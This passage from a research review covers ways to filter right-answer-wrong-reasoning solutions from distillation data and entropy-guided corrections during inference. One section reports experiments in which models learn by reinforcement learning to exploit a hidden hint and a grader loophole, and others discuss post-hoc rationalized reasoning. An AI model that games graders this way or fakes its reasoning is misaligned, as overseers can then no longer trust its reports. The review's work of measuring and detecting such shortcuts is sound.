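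To measure how the restart point affects repairs, researchers could restart the same failed solutions from four places: the entropy peak, a random step at a similar position, the boundary the auditor chooses without seeing entropy, and the boundary the auditor chooses after seeing it. Running each restart with and without a hint would separate the effect of the restart point from the effect of the hint. The training sets would need equal numbers of accepted repairs to the same problems.

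## Filtering out right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Most of the repair methods above keep a new attempt if it ends in the right answer. They therefore also keep spurious solutions, where the answer is right but the reasoning is invalid or works backward from the answer. A student model trained on these solutions learns to copy the bad reasoning.

Some spurious solutions reach the right answer by luck. *EntroCoT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MetaMathQA, a large set of worked solutions. Jerry takes two 2-gram antacids that are 5 per cent zinc and x 1-gram antacids that are 15 per cent zinc, for 650 milligrams of zinc in all. The solution counts the zinc in only one of the 2-gram tablets, gets x = 3.67, and rounds down to 3, the right answer, on the grounds that tablets are taken whole.

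Other solutions seem to have been steered toward a known answer. In an example from NuminaMath, another such dataset, a dune buggy spends equal times at 60, 72 and 42 miles per hour, so its average speed is 58. The solution wrongly uses the harmonic mean and calculates 55.19, but then gives 58 as its answer. Rounding can't explain the difference, so the writer probably already knew the answer.

Faults like these are easy to misread. In the paper's third example, the task is to find the day on which most people can attend a meeting. Counting the people who can't attend and choosing the day with the fewest absences is a valid method, but the solution miscounts them. The paper identifies the error as counting absences.

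Showing a model the answer makes spurious reasoning more likely, because the model can choose each step to fit that answer. In the earlier example, the teacher got 25 × 12 = 300 by subtracting the known answer from 400, and a student that reads this doesn't learn how to find the product. On a harder problem, the model may just state the reference answer.

### HEAL's ratio of surprise to uncertainty

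PURE (Perplexity-Uncertainty Ratio Estimator), the filter that Zhang and colleagues apply to HEAL's hinted and repaired solutions, gives each step t the score

R(t) = PPL(t) / (U(t) + 0.01)

PPL(t) is the perplexity of the step given the question and the earlier steps. The uncertainty U(t) is the surprisal of the right answer after the step is added, in both the formula and the accompanying text. The 0.01 prevents division by zero.

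The idea is that a jump to the answer should surprise a reader who hasn't seen the answer, and leave that reader certain of it. PURE ignores the last two steps, which normally just state the answer. It scores each solution by the highest peak among the remaining steps, then drops the 20% of solutions with the highest scores.

| Step | Perplexity | Answer uncertainty after the step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
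| An ordinary early step | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| A jump to the answer | 6 | 0.05 | 100 |
| An ordinary late step | 1.3 | 0.001 | 118 |

The late step scores higher than the jump, although its wording is predictable and it adds no new information. Its ratio is high only because the answer was already certain. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so every step after the answer becomes certain scores about 100 or more. An early step with an uncertainty of 3.0 would need a perplexity of 301 to score as high.

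This matters because Xu, He and colleagues found that reasoning models often settle on an answer about halfway through or earlier. The models then check it over many steps, so leaving out two steps helps little with such a solution. Its score will be roughly 100 times the perplexity of the most surprising checking step, which could be the start of a valid second method.

Comparing uncertainty before and after each step would remove this problem. If uncertainty is 3.0 nats before the jump, it falls by 2.95 nats there and barely changes at the late step. But a sound step that completes the calculation would also cause a large fall, so perplexity would still be needed to distinguish it from the jump.

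Perplexity may not be able to do that, because it averages over the whole step. Suppose the model works back from 100 to write "300", a token it would otherwise give a probability of 5 per cent. That token has a surprisal of 3.0 nats. In a 12-token step whose other tokens are nearly certain, the average surprisal is 0.25 nats and the perplexity is only 1.28, lower than in either ordinary step in the table.

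### What PURE removed

Without PURE, HEAL's 14-billion-parameter student scored 42.08 per cent on AIME 2024 instead of 53.96. In an earlier version of the paper, removing the filter lowered the score by 3.7 points on AIME 2025, 2.2 on MATH-500 and 4.2 on OlympiadBench.

Without the filter, the student's AIME 2024 score is almost the same as the 42.29 it reached with no local repairs, so unfiltered repairs seem not to have helped on that test. The filter's effect is surprisingly large given how few solutions it removes. If PURE removed a fifth of the hinted and repaired solutions, leaving it out added only about 900 solutions to a set of 9,400. The test is also small, and the ablation has no version that removes a random fifth, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on which solutions PURE removed.

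Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge the reasoning in 30 solutions from each of six groups. It counted a solution as acceptable if the reasoning was valid or had only minor gaps.

| Group | Acceptable | Invalid reasoning | Works back from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without the answer | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer shown from the start, before PURE | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Answer shown from the start, after PURE | 28 | 1 | 1 |
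| Repaired, before PURE | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| Repaired, after PURE | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Rejected by PURE | 13 | 7 | 10 |

Problematic repairs fell from 8 in 30 to 3 in 30. With samples this small, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time. The last row is better evidence, since 17 of the 30 rejected solutions were problematic, far more than among the repairs PURE kept (p < 0.001). PURE does preferentially reject solutions with bad reasoning, even though its formula is weak.

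PURE also rejected 13 acceptable solutions. If the rates in the last two rows hold generally, it catches about three in five problematic repairs and discards about one in nine sound ones. The paper calls it a useful heuristic and does not claim that every solution it keeps is correct step by step.

### Testing each part of a solution with rollouts

EntroCoT uses entropy only to decide where to cut a solution, and uses rollouts to judge the resulting pieces. It runs DeepSeek-R1 over the solution and computes the entropy at each token from the model's five most likely options. It then splits the text into a beginning, middle and end, and makes more cuts in the sections with more high-entropy tokens. Within each section, it cuts at high-entropy positions that are far apart.

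This produces five segments. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, continues the solution eight times from the end of each of the first four. EntroCoT leaves out the fifth because it may contain the answer. It keeps the solution only if the share of successful continuations never falls from one segment to the next. In the dune buggy example, a model continuing from the harmonic mean would tend to answer 55, so the share should fall there and the solution should fail the test.

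Eight rollouts give a noisy estimate, however, and the test compares four of them. These are the chances that a solution passes, given its true success probability at each cut:

| True success probability at the four cuts | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 50%, 50% | 0.1% |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 11% |
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 21% |
| 50%, 60%, 80%, 95% | 57% |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 79% |

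A solution with a serious mistake in the middle almost never passes the test. But the test also rejects 43 per cent of solutions in which every segment helps, as in the fourth row, and it favours problems that the small model nearly always solves. EntroCoT discarded 13 per cent of MetaMathQA and about 45 per cent of NuminaMath, and many of the discarded solutions were probably sound.

Even so, students did better on what was left. These are average accuracies on six mathematical benchmarks:

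| Student and training set | All solutions | Random cuts | High-entropy cuts, not spread out | EntroCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MetaMathQA | 25.94% | 24.62% | 25.49% | 28.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NuminaMath | 32.48% | 33.13% | 32.78% | 35.19% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | 25.18% | 25.33% | 25.39% | 27.58% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 40.88% | 40.67% | 39.20% | 46.05% |

The version with random cuts also favours easy problems but did no better overall than training on everything, so EntroCoT's gain is unlikely to come from selecting easy problems. In three of the four rows, between 40 and 55 per cent of the gain comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems.

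The table doesn't show whether entropy matters, because high-entropy cuts were no better than random ones unless they were also far apart. Li and colleagues did not test evenly spaced cuts that ignore entropy. Those might work just as well, since spacing alone ensures that each segment contains enough reasoning to change the success probability. When cuts are close together, the prefixes being compared are nearly identical, so the measured differences are mostly noise. Filtering with close cuts left 395,000 solutions on NuminaMath, compared with 480,000 for EntroCoT, but it left slightly more than EntroCoT on MetaMathQA.

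Testing NuminaMath takes about 27 million rollouts. The team used 96 GPUs for these and another 64 to run DeepSeek-R1.

### Certainty that comes too early

A model that takes a shortcut may be confident in its answer before it has worked through any of the problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, look for this pattern by interrupting the model after each step and making it answer. They measure its confidence as the negative entropy of the answer's first token, then take the area under the confidence curve for the whole solution. A large area means the model was confident from early on.

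The team produced shortcuts in three ways. In the first, the prompt included a statement that a Stanford professor thought a particular answer was correct. In the second, the question's index number was secretly the right answer, and the model learned to use it through reinforcement learning. In the third, the training grader also accepted any multiple of 5. A solution counted as a shortcut if its answer passed only with the hint or loophole in place.

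These are the AUCs for telling shortcuts from honest solutions to mathematical problems, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

| Measure of confidence | Professor's hint | Hidden hint | Multiples of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the forced answer | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Agreement among eight sampled answers | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

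The probability of the right answer, which PURE also uses, worked well when the shortcut led to the right answer. It failed when the shortcut led to a wrong one, because the model committed early to a wrong multiple of 5. The AUC was then 0.10, which means the measure ranked the two groups almost exactly backwards. HEAL avoids this problem because all its repairs are supposed to end in the right answer.

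GPT-4o was much less effective at finding shortcuts by reading the written reasoning, with F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.64 on these three tests, compared with 0.73 to 0.91 for the entropy method. Sampling eight answers at each step did about as well as entropy on two of the tests but took roughly ten times as long as the entropy method. All the methods did worse on programming questions, where the first token gives less information about a long answer. The same problem can affect numbers, since 300 and 325 have the same first token if a model writes digits one at a time.

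Models also settle on an answer early when a problem is easy, so early certainty isn't always a sign of bad reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used only challenging mathematical questions, so their detector might raise more false alarms on a set that includes easy ones. For repaired solutions, one would also need to remove the hint before forcing an answer, because otherwise the model could copy the answer from it at every step, however good its reasoning.

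The team also found that two leading reward models, which score responses for use in training, tended to accept shortcuts. Among the mathematical responses they accepted, the share with the right answer was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share with honest reasoning. The gap narrowed when the team appended a one-sentence warning to the responses the detector had flagged. A plain warning worked better than one that gave a probability.

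### Scoring a step by taking it out

Perplexity can also show how much the rest of a text relies on a step. In *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cui, He and colleagues try deleting each step in turn and recalculate the perplexity of what remains. They remove the step whose absence leaves the lowest perplexity, then repeat until perplexity rises past a set limit. If a deletion leaves a gap, a language model merges the step into its neighbour, for example by writing (40 − 4) × 3/4 instead of two separate calculations.

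In a test on MATH problems, the model averaged 367 tokens per solution before training and solved 64.2 per cent. After training on shortened solutions, these were the results at two lengths:

| Steps removed | Accuracy at 141–145 tokens | Accuracy at 112–117 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Those the text needs least | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| Random | 65.6% | 55.1% |
| Those the text needs most | 62.3% | 53.9% |

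The random control makes this good evidence that the score finds steps that can be removed. The first steps removed were empty phrases and repetitions of the question, followed by statements of plans, such as "Combine like terms". As in the compression experiments described earlier, a sentence can be redundant in the finished text even though the choice it states was decisive.

The method is designed to shorten reasoning and would be a poor way to find mistakes, because later steps can depend on a wrong one. In the earlier example, the model writes that 25 × 12 is 325 and then that 400 − 325 is 75. Deleting the false product would leave the 325 in the next line unexplained, so perplexity would rise and the method would mark the error as essential.

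Cui and colleagues' score might do better at catching steps that the answer doesn't depend on. In the dune buggy solution, the final answer of 58 doesn't depend on the harmonic mean, so deleting that calculation might raise perplexity only slightly. They did not test the score on spurious solutions.

### What happens to students trained on such solutions

Filtering helps only if training on the removed solutions would harm the model. Lee and colleagues published the most careful test of this in July 2026. Qwen3-8B scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on solutions written to reach a given answer than when trained on unaided solutions to the same 935 problems.

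The length of the solutions does not explain the loss of accuracy. Solutions written towards the answer tended to be shorter, so the team cut the others to the same length and trained on the shortened solutions. Accuracy stayed at 95.0 per cent.

About half of the accuracy lost by the model trained on aided solutions came from its failure to stop writing. It gave no usable answer to 7.4 per cent of the problems, compared with 0.4 per cent for the model trained on unaided solutions. On problems where both models finished, it was still 9.5 percentage points less accurate. It wrote longer solutions than the other model even though it was trained on shorter ones, apparently because it had seen few examples of how to search for an unknown answer.

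#### Chains that give the answer first

To find out which solutions did the harm, the team divided the 935 by whether they stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning. They trained a model on each part, and as a control trained two more on unaided solutions to the same problems:

| Solutions written towards the answer | Number | MATH-500 accuracy | Accuracy with unaided solutions | Loss |
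|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the first fifth | 438 | 64.2% | 94.0% | 29.8 points |
| Answer later or never | 497 | 86.2% | 94.8% | 8.6 points |

Chains that stated the answer first did about 3.5 times as much damage as those that derived it. The figures in the table come from one training run, in which the gap between the two kinds of chain was 22 points. In two more runs, the gap was 13 and 18 points.

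A simple filter that drops the early-answer chains raised accuracy from 78.9 to 85.1 per cent, averaged over the three runs. This recovered about 6 of the 16 percentage points lost.

Deleting only the line that first stated the answer, typically 1.4 per cent of the text, worked better. When the team did this to each of the 438 chains, accuracy rose from 64.2 to 88.8 per cent, so that line seems to cause much of the harm by itself. Yet 49 per cent of the unaided solutions to the same problems also mentioned the answer in the first fifth, and training on them did no visible harm. A model working without help may find the answer quickly or write the same number by chance. An early answer is therefore a warning sign mainly in solutions whose writer had already seen it.

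No one has tested whether PURE catches these chains. Stating the answer early should reduce answer uncertainty to nearly zero and raise the ratio, but reaching the answer by valid reasoning halfway through does the same. PURE's score ignores where in the solution the peak occurs.

#### How far the result extends

Across eight models, the loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. It was largest in the models that became most prone to state the answer early when they could see it (r = 0.96). This makes it possible to check a teacher with only a small sample of solutions and no training. The team used this relation to predict a loss of 17.4 points for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron-8B, a model from another family, and then measured 17.6.

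Training on solutions from two other teachers lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.8 and 10.2 points, and training on programming solutions written with the reference in view led to a drop of about 9 points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge did not clearly fall, which the team attributes to these tests requiring little derivation.

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. The loss on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 to 4.3 points when the team still showed the model the answer but told it to derive the answer from scratch and reveal it only at the end.

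### Telling the model to hide the answer

A related instruction can backfire. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied reasoning that a model writes backwards from a finished response. They measured how far the response steers each token:

A = (1/n) Σ [ H(j, response hidden) − H(j, response shown) ]

H(j) is the entropy at token j of the same text, calculated once with the response in the context and once without. A is large when the response makes the next word much easier to predict. At the false product in the earlier example, entropy is 0.20 nats without the answer, so an answer that reduced it to zero would contribute 0.20 to the sum.

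They also measured how many of the response's distinctive words appear in the reasoning, and how much easier the reasoning makes it to predict the response. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on questions people had put to chatbots, rescaled so that lower means less dependence:

| Instruction | Shared words | Steering of each token | Predictability of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the response | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
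| The same, but don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Write an abstract outline first, then follow it | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced copying but made each token depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who can't stop thinking of a white bear after being told not to. The analogy is loose, and they did not test the mechanism. The outline, which lists operations such as planning, inference and checking without giving any values, reduced all three measures.

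Their training results are harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 fell from 70.0 to 33.3 per cent after training on reasoning written backwards with the plain instruction. With outlines, the score was 40.0 per cent, or 44.2 per cent when a teacher specially trained to use outlines wrote the reasoning. But the training questions contained little competition mathematics, and the AIME comparison includes no student trained on forward reasoning about the same questions. The subject matter may therefore explain more of the fall than the direction of the reasoning does.

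The team did include forward reasoning in a smaller test on open-ended questions. The student scored 45.2 after training on forward reasoning, 44.0 after plain backward reasoning and 48.2 with outlines. Plain backward reasoning lowered the score only slightly on these questions, where many different responses are acceptable.

Steering could be a useful filter for HEAL. PURE evaluates each repair only without the answer, so it can't distinguish a step that is surprising because it is original from one that is surprising because the answer dictated it. Comparing evaluations with and without the answer would address this directly.

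### Why HEAL gained anyway

HEAL trains students partly on solutions written with the answer in view, and its students improved. This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, because the two teams asked different questions:

| | Lee and colleagues | HEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to a solution written with the answer | An unaided solution to the same problem | For repaired problems, usually no solution at all |
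| Share of training set written with the answer in view | 100% | 39% |
| When the writer saw the answer | Before the first step | Before the first step, or after a prefix written without it |
| Student's MATH-500 accuracy before training | 95.2% | 81.1% (Qwen2.5-14B) |

Training on flawed solutions can improve a model, but less than training on sound ones would. Lee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 79.6 to 82.4 per cent on MATH-500 after training on solutions written to reach a known answer, and to 89.7 per cent after training on solutions written without that help. Comparing the results only with the untrained model would have hidden most of the harm done by the flawed solutions.

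HEAL's main comparison is stricter than that, since students trained with HEAL beat those trained on ordinary rejection sampling with similar resources. The closest experiment by Lee and colleagues gave the opposite result. They trained Qwen3-8B on its unaided solutions together with hinted solutions to the problems it had failed, as STaR does. The hinted solutions made up 46 per cent of the training set and covered new problems, but accuracy fell to 91.2 per cent, from 95.2 per cent with the unaided solutions alone. With the weaker DeepSeek model, adding hinted solutions lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

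HEAL's own baselines are consistent with this. STaR did worse than rejection sampling for all three of HEAL's student models, and on AIME 2024 HEAL's repairs brought no benefit without PURE. So hinted solutions to hard problems seem to help only under favourable conditions, which may include a sound beginning, a filter and a student with room to improve. The size of PURE's effect remains puzzling. PURE removed a fifth of the solutions and added 12 points on AIME 2024, whereas Lee and colleagues removed nearly half of theirs and recovered 6 of 16 points.

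HEAL's data would allow a fairer comparison. Its repaired set includes problems that the teacher solved exactly once in 30 attempts, so those problems have an unaided solution to compare with the repairs. Training one student on the unaided solutions and another on the repairs would measure how much seeing the answer hurts the training data on the hard problems HEAL was designed for.

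## Interventions while the model is answering

The training methods above can check every new attempt against a known answer. No known answer is available when a model is answering a new question, so a correction method has to use the model's own output to decide when to intervene and whether the new text is better than the old. Most of the methods in this section use entropy to decide when to intervene, and several also use it to compare the new text with the old.

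### GUARD's three branches

Zhu and colleagues designed GUARD around the early failure onsets described above. It checks the entropy only at the first token of each new paragraph. If that entropy is above the 90th percentile of all token entropies so far in the solution, the model writes three continuations of 200 tokens each. One is what the model would have written anyway. The second begins with "Wait," and the third with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest average token entropy, and the model continues from there.

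Suppose the 90th percentile so far is 1.1 nats. If a new paragraph opens at 1.3, GUARD branches. If the three continuations average 0.34, 0.29 and 0.37 nats, it keeps the one that begins with "Wait,". Because the threshold comes from the solution itself, it adapts to each model and problem, but GUARD will also probably branch somewhere in almost any long solution, right or wrong.

The team allowed 10,000 tokens per answer. After 8,000, GUARD stops branching, and if the model is about to write "Wait", GUARD inserts the marker that ends the reasoning instead, so the model has to answer.

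GUARD raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming from 36.2 to 45.0 per cent for a 1.5B-parameter model, from 51.3 to 59.8 per cent for a 7B model and from 61.8 to 71.3 per cent for a 32B model. It also made solutions 10 to 15 per cent longer. For the 7B model, a majority vote among four complete solutions reached only 53.4 per cent and used about three times as many tokens as GUARD.

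### What the stopping rule contributes

The team removed one part of GUARD at a time from the 7B model:

| Version | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 51.3% | 6,000 |
| Full GUARD | 59.8% | 6,700 |
| Without the unchanged branch | 54.3% | 5,900 |
| Without "Let me reconsider:" | 55.4% | 5,900 |
| Without "Wait," | 57.1% | 5,800 |
| Without the stopping rule | 53.0% | 7,900 |

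Without the stopping rule, branching at uncertain paragraphs gained 1.7 points over the plain model and made the average solution 1,900 tokens longer. The rule may partly repair a problem that branching creates, since extra rounds of reconsidering push more solutions to the limit. The stopping rule was not tested on its own, and it might deliver much of the 8.5-point gain without measuring entropy.

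Zhu and colleagues also did not test a version that branches at random paragraph breaks. In the closest test, they tried other thresholds, and GUARD scored 58.0 per cent at the 85th percentile and 54.8 per cent at the 95th. Changing the threshold changes how often GUARD branches as well as where, so these scores are weak evidence of whether entropy picks the right paragraphs.

The scores are also noisy. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy was 53.3, 60.0 and 36.7 per cent at the 85th, 90th and 95th percentiles. That benchmark accounts for about two-fifths of the 7B model's average gain. The default settings are also the best of those tested on the same eight benchmarks, which probably inflates the reported gain.

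In each of the paper's three worked examples, the entropy spike marks a place where the reasoning is still correct but the solution could go another way. In one, GUARD steps in when the model is about to doubt a correct equation because its coefficients are large. In another, the model is about to reject a correct wavelength because it seems too long. In the third, it is about to keep testing numbers one by one instead of looking for a proof.

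The first example also shows that choosing a branch doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. The text that GUARD kept gives 4 × 1521 × 1269 as 7,718,596 instead of 7,720,596. It then gives the square root of 10,892,000 as 3,300, although 3,300 squared is 10,890,000. The two errors cancel and the final answer is right, so this is a spurious solution of the kind discussed in the previous section.

### REWIND: rewriting from just before a peak

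REWIND, a method from Ding and colleagues, rewrites longer stretches of text. It builds on Power Sampling, which cuts a draft at a random token, has the model rewrite everything after the cut, and then accepts or rejects the rewrite using the model's own probabilities. In their setup, the model produces its answer in 16 blocks, with ten rewrites from random cuts in each. REWIND adds one more rewrite per block and uses entropy to choose where that one starts.

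REWIND starts from the token with the highest entropy in the draft. Among that token and the five before it, it picks the one with the largest rise in entropy over the previous token. Then it looks back up to ten tokens for a comma, full stop, line break or similar mark, and cuts there. For example, if six successive tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6, the last token has the highest entropy but the third has the largest rise, so REWIND would cut at the nearest such mark before the third.

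This means the cut is never more than 14 tokens before the peak. If the surge comes a full step after the mistake, REWIND keeps the mistake and rewrites what follows.

#### The theory behind the largest rise

The argument for using the rise splits entropy into two parts:

H(t) = A(t) + B(t)

It assumes that the model is following one of several interpretations of the text so far. A(t) is how uncertain the next token would still be, on average, if the interpretation were known. B(t) is the mutual information between the next token and the interpretation, so it is large when different interpretations predict different tokens.

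Suppose B jumps by at least Γ at one position and rises by at most γ at nearby positions, while A never changes by more than L between neighbouring tokens. Entropy then rises by at least Γ − L at the jump and at most γ + L nearby, so the largest rise is certain to mark the jump if Γ − γ > 2L. With Γ = 0.6, γ = 0.1 and L = 0.2, entropy rises by at least 0.4 at the jump and at most 0.3 nearby. If L is 0.3 instead, the largest rise may occur at a different position.

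The condition on L is hard to meet, because grammar and wording alone can change entropy a lot from one token to the next. Even correct solutions normally contain large jumps. In the team's own MATH-500 data, the largest rise in entropy between neighbouring tokens averaged 1.91 nats in correct solutions and 2.66 in wrong ones.

#### How REWIND judges a rewrite

REWIND scores the old and new text over the same number of tokens after the cut:

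score = Σ [ 4 ln p(token) − ln q(token) ]

Here p is the model's ordinary probability and q is its probability at temperature 0.25, the temperature at which the model writes the text. REWIND always accepts a rewrite with a higher score. If the score is lower by d, it accepts the rewrite with probability exp(−d), which is 37 per cent for d = 1.

With these settings, lowering the temperature to 0.25 raises every probability to the fourth power and rescales, so q(token) = p(token)⁴ / Σ p(v)⁴. Each term in the score then becomes ln Σ p(v)⁴, which doesn't depend on the token the model wrote. The term is zero when the model is certain and falls as it becomes less certain. In the toy sum of 3 and 4, it is −2.34 at the uncertain first position and −0.12 at the second, whether the model writes "7" or "8" there. REWIND's test is therefore close to GUARD's, since both favor the continuation along which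 the model is less uncertain.

#### Does the place matter?

REWIND had the highest accuracy in all 15 combinations of three models and five benchmarks. The most useful results are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where the team compared different places for the extra rewrite. Each version except the first moves the cut back to the nearest punctuation:

| Extra rewrite in each block | Accuracy |
|---|---|
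| None | 72.6% |
| From a random punctuation mark | 73.2% |
| From the entropy peak | 74.2% |
| From a random token among the six ending at the peak | 75.2% |
| From the largest rise among those six | 77.6% |

Here 4.4 of the 5.0 points depend on where the cut goes, a larger share than in HEAL or ReCon. The comparison is somewhat biased towards entropy, because each block has already had ten random rewrites and an eleventh is unlikely to add much.

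The last three rows are harder to interpret because their cuts are at most five tokens apart before the move to punctuation, and must often end up at the same comma. The 3.4-point gap between the peak and the largest rise is surprisingly large for such a small shift. Across three runs, the standard deviation was 1.6 points for REWIND and 2.0 for random rewrites alone, so some of these differences may be noise.

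Entropy did best of the signals compared on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2025, though on AIME it tied with one minus the probability of the most likely token. The two signals usually peak in much the same places, but on MATH-500 the alternative scored 70.6 per cent, seven points less than entropy and two points less than having no guided rewrite. Small changes to the procedure also lowered the score substantially. Searching up to 20 tokens before the peak instead of five reduced it to 73.6 per cent, and adding more punctuation marks reduced it to 74.0. The method seems to depend on settings that happen to suit these benchmarks.

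#### Repairs and regressions

On MATH-500, REWIND solved an average of 46 problems that random rewrites alone got wrong and missed 21 that they got right, a net gain of 25 out of 500. Two runs of the same random procedure would also give different results on some problems, so REWIND itself didn't cause all 67 differences.

The team read through the problems that REWIND still failed. In about a third of them, or 7.6 per cent of all problems, the model was confidently wrong and showed no clear entropy spike. In the other two-thirds, entropy did spike, but rewriting didn't lead to a right answer. The team calls these cases "detected", but the benchmark doesn't label where the first error occurs, so the spike may have been far from it.

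REWIND generates about 9.3 times as many tokens as writing a single solution, although nearly all of the extra tokens come from the random rewrites.

### Adjusting one token at a time

Other methods change the probabilities of a single token and write no spare text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, propose Minimal Test-Time Intervention. When entropy passes a threshold, the model calculates its next-token probabilities twice, once normally and once with the words "OUTPUT ERROR" added to the end of the text. It then shifts probability away from tokens that the added words make more likely:

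ln p′(v) = 1.5 ln p(v) − 0.5 ln p(v | "OUTPUT ERROR") + constant

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 50 and 40 per cent, and the added words change these to 60 and 20 per cent. The adjusted weights are 0.46 and 0.57, so the second token overtakes the first. Lowering the temperature could not change their order.

With the threshold at 0.5 nats, the method adjusted 22 per cent of the tokens written by DeepSeek-R1-7B, and the average score on general, science and programming tests rose from 61.7 to 71.0 per cent. About a third of this gain came from GPQA, where the model had scored 29 per cent because it kept repeating itself. The model always wrote its most likely token, which makes repetition more common. Almost any disturbance might have broken the loop. Replacing "OUTPUT ERROR" with "apple" also gave better results than no intervention, though the improvement was smaller.

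One test varied which tokens received guidance. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 73.8 per cent without guidance and 73.3 per cent with guidance at every token. It scored 78.3 per cent with guidance only where entropy was above 1.5 nats, which was about 2 per cent of tokens, and 71.7 per cent with guidance only at the remaining tokens. Guiding the high-entropy tokens worked better, but that group was much smaller than the other, so a random 2 per cent of tokens would have been a closer control.

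The differences could also be due to chance. At the highest threshold, the method intervened on about one in 10,000 of the tokens that another model, Ling-mini-2.0, generated for AIME 2024, yet the score was five points above the baseline. So few interventions are unlikely to have had such a large effect.

#### A correction calculated on the spot

*Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SRGen, a method that intervenes when a token's entropy is more than four standard deviations above the average for the previous 25 tokens. If those tokens average 0.2 nats with a standard deviation of 0.25, the threshold is 1.2 nats.

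SRGen then calculates a small vector and adds it to the model's internal state just before the model turns that state into token probabilities. Three steps of gradient descent choose the vector so as to reduce

(1 − λ) · (surprisal of the text so far) + λ · (entropy of the next token)

The second term makes the model more decisive, while the first stops it from becoming decisive by drifting to common words that don't fit the context. Mu and colleagues prove that minimising the sum of the two terms amounts to minimising entropy subject to a limit on how badly the corrected model fits the earlier text. SRGen discards the vector after one token.

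SRGen's formula does not refer to the right answer. In the example of 25 × 16 − 25 × 12, a correction that only raised the model's probability of computing the two products from 60 to 90 per cent would cut its probability of success from 43 to about 15 per cent. SRGen helps if fitting the earlier text also makes the better option more probable, or if the option the model already rates most probable is usually the better one.

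The intervention usually helped in the experiments. The biggest gain was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, from 49.3 to 61.3 per cent over five runs. The same model gained 7.4 points on AIME 2025, but only 0.2 on AMC problems and 1.3 on GPQA.

Three of these teams tested that model on AIME 2024:

| Method | Token limit | Choice of tokens | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
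| GUARD | 10,000 | Always the most likely | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| SRGen | 32,768 | Sampled | 49.3% | 61.3% |
| Minimal Test-Time Intervention, best threshold | 32,768 | Sampled | 54.2% | 62.9% |

The final scores are within three points of each other, but the baselines differ by 21. GUARD's 27-point gain is large mainly because its baseline is low, probably due to the tight token limit and the lack of sampling. Still, GUARD reached a similar score with a much smaller token allowance.

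#### Searching or asking for help

Uncertainty can also trigger other kinds of correction. PREGU starts a search from the first uncertain point in the reasoning. In ExpSeek, a web agent (a model that carries out tasks on the internet) requests a hint drawn from past experience when its entropy is high. The hint can supply knowledge the agent lacks, which branching and sharpening cannot do. But an agent that is confidently wrong has low entropy, so it won't request a hint.

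### UPTURN: learning where to redirect

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents UPTURN, which trains a small network to choose where to intervene, rather than using uncertainty.

UPTURN starts from a finished solution. A classifier called the gate estimates whether the answer is correct, and counts any solution without an answer as a failure. If the gate flags the solution, a second network with about 130,000 parameters scores the blank lines between paragraphs, using a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model to process the text. UPTURN keeps everything up to the highest-scoring blank line and deletes the rest. It then adds the user message "Resolve this concisely." and the model continues. The kept and new text together must fit within the original 8,192-token limit.

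To train the second network, the team took failed solutions to problems with known answers, tried eight cut points in each, and sampled eight continuations from every cut point. The network's reward for a cut point was the share of continuations that reached the correct answer. It therefore learned to predict where a restart works without having to locate the error.

#### "Wait" compared with a new message

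Jeon and colleagues first tried inserting short texts into the model's own reasoning at ten points along failed AIME 2026 solutions. They used "Wait" and "Hmm", instructions to try another method, and irrelevant words such as "turtle". None of these did much better than letting the model continue from the same point with nothing added. The same texts worked much better when sent as a new user message, and even an empty message raised accuracy.

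This makes the wording of GUARD's branches look less important. GUARD inserts "Wait," and "Let me reconsider:", and similar phrases had little effect here. Its gain from these branches may come mostly from having three continuations to choose from.

#### Results and other placements

Across four models and six mathematical benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 37.1 per cent for 32 ordinary solutions per problem to 55.3 per cent for 16 solutions with corrections. Sampling more solutions doesn't raise their average accuracy, so the baseline didn't benefit from its extra attempts. Comparing one answer per problem from each method is fairer. When the gate chose that answer, accuracy was 52.0 per cent for ordinary solutions and 63.0 per cent with corrections.

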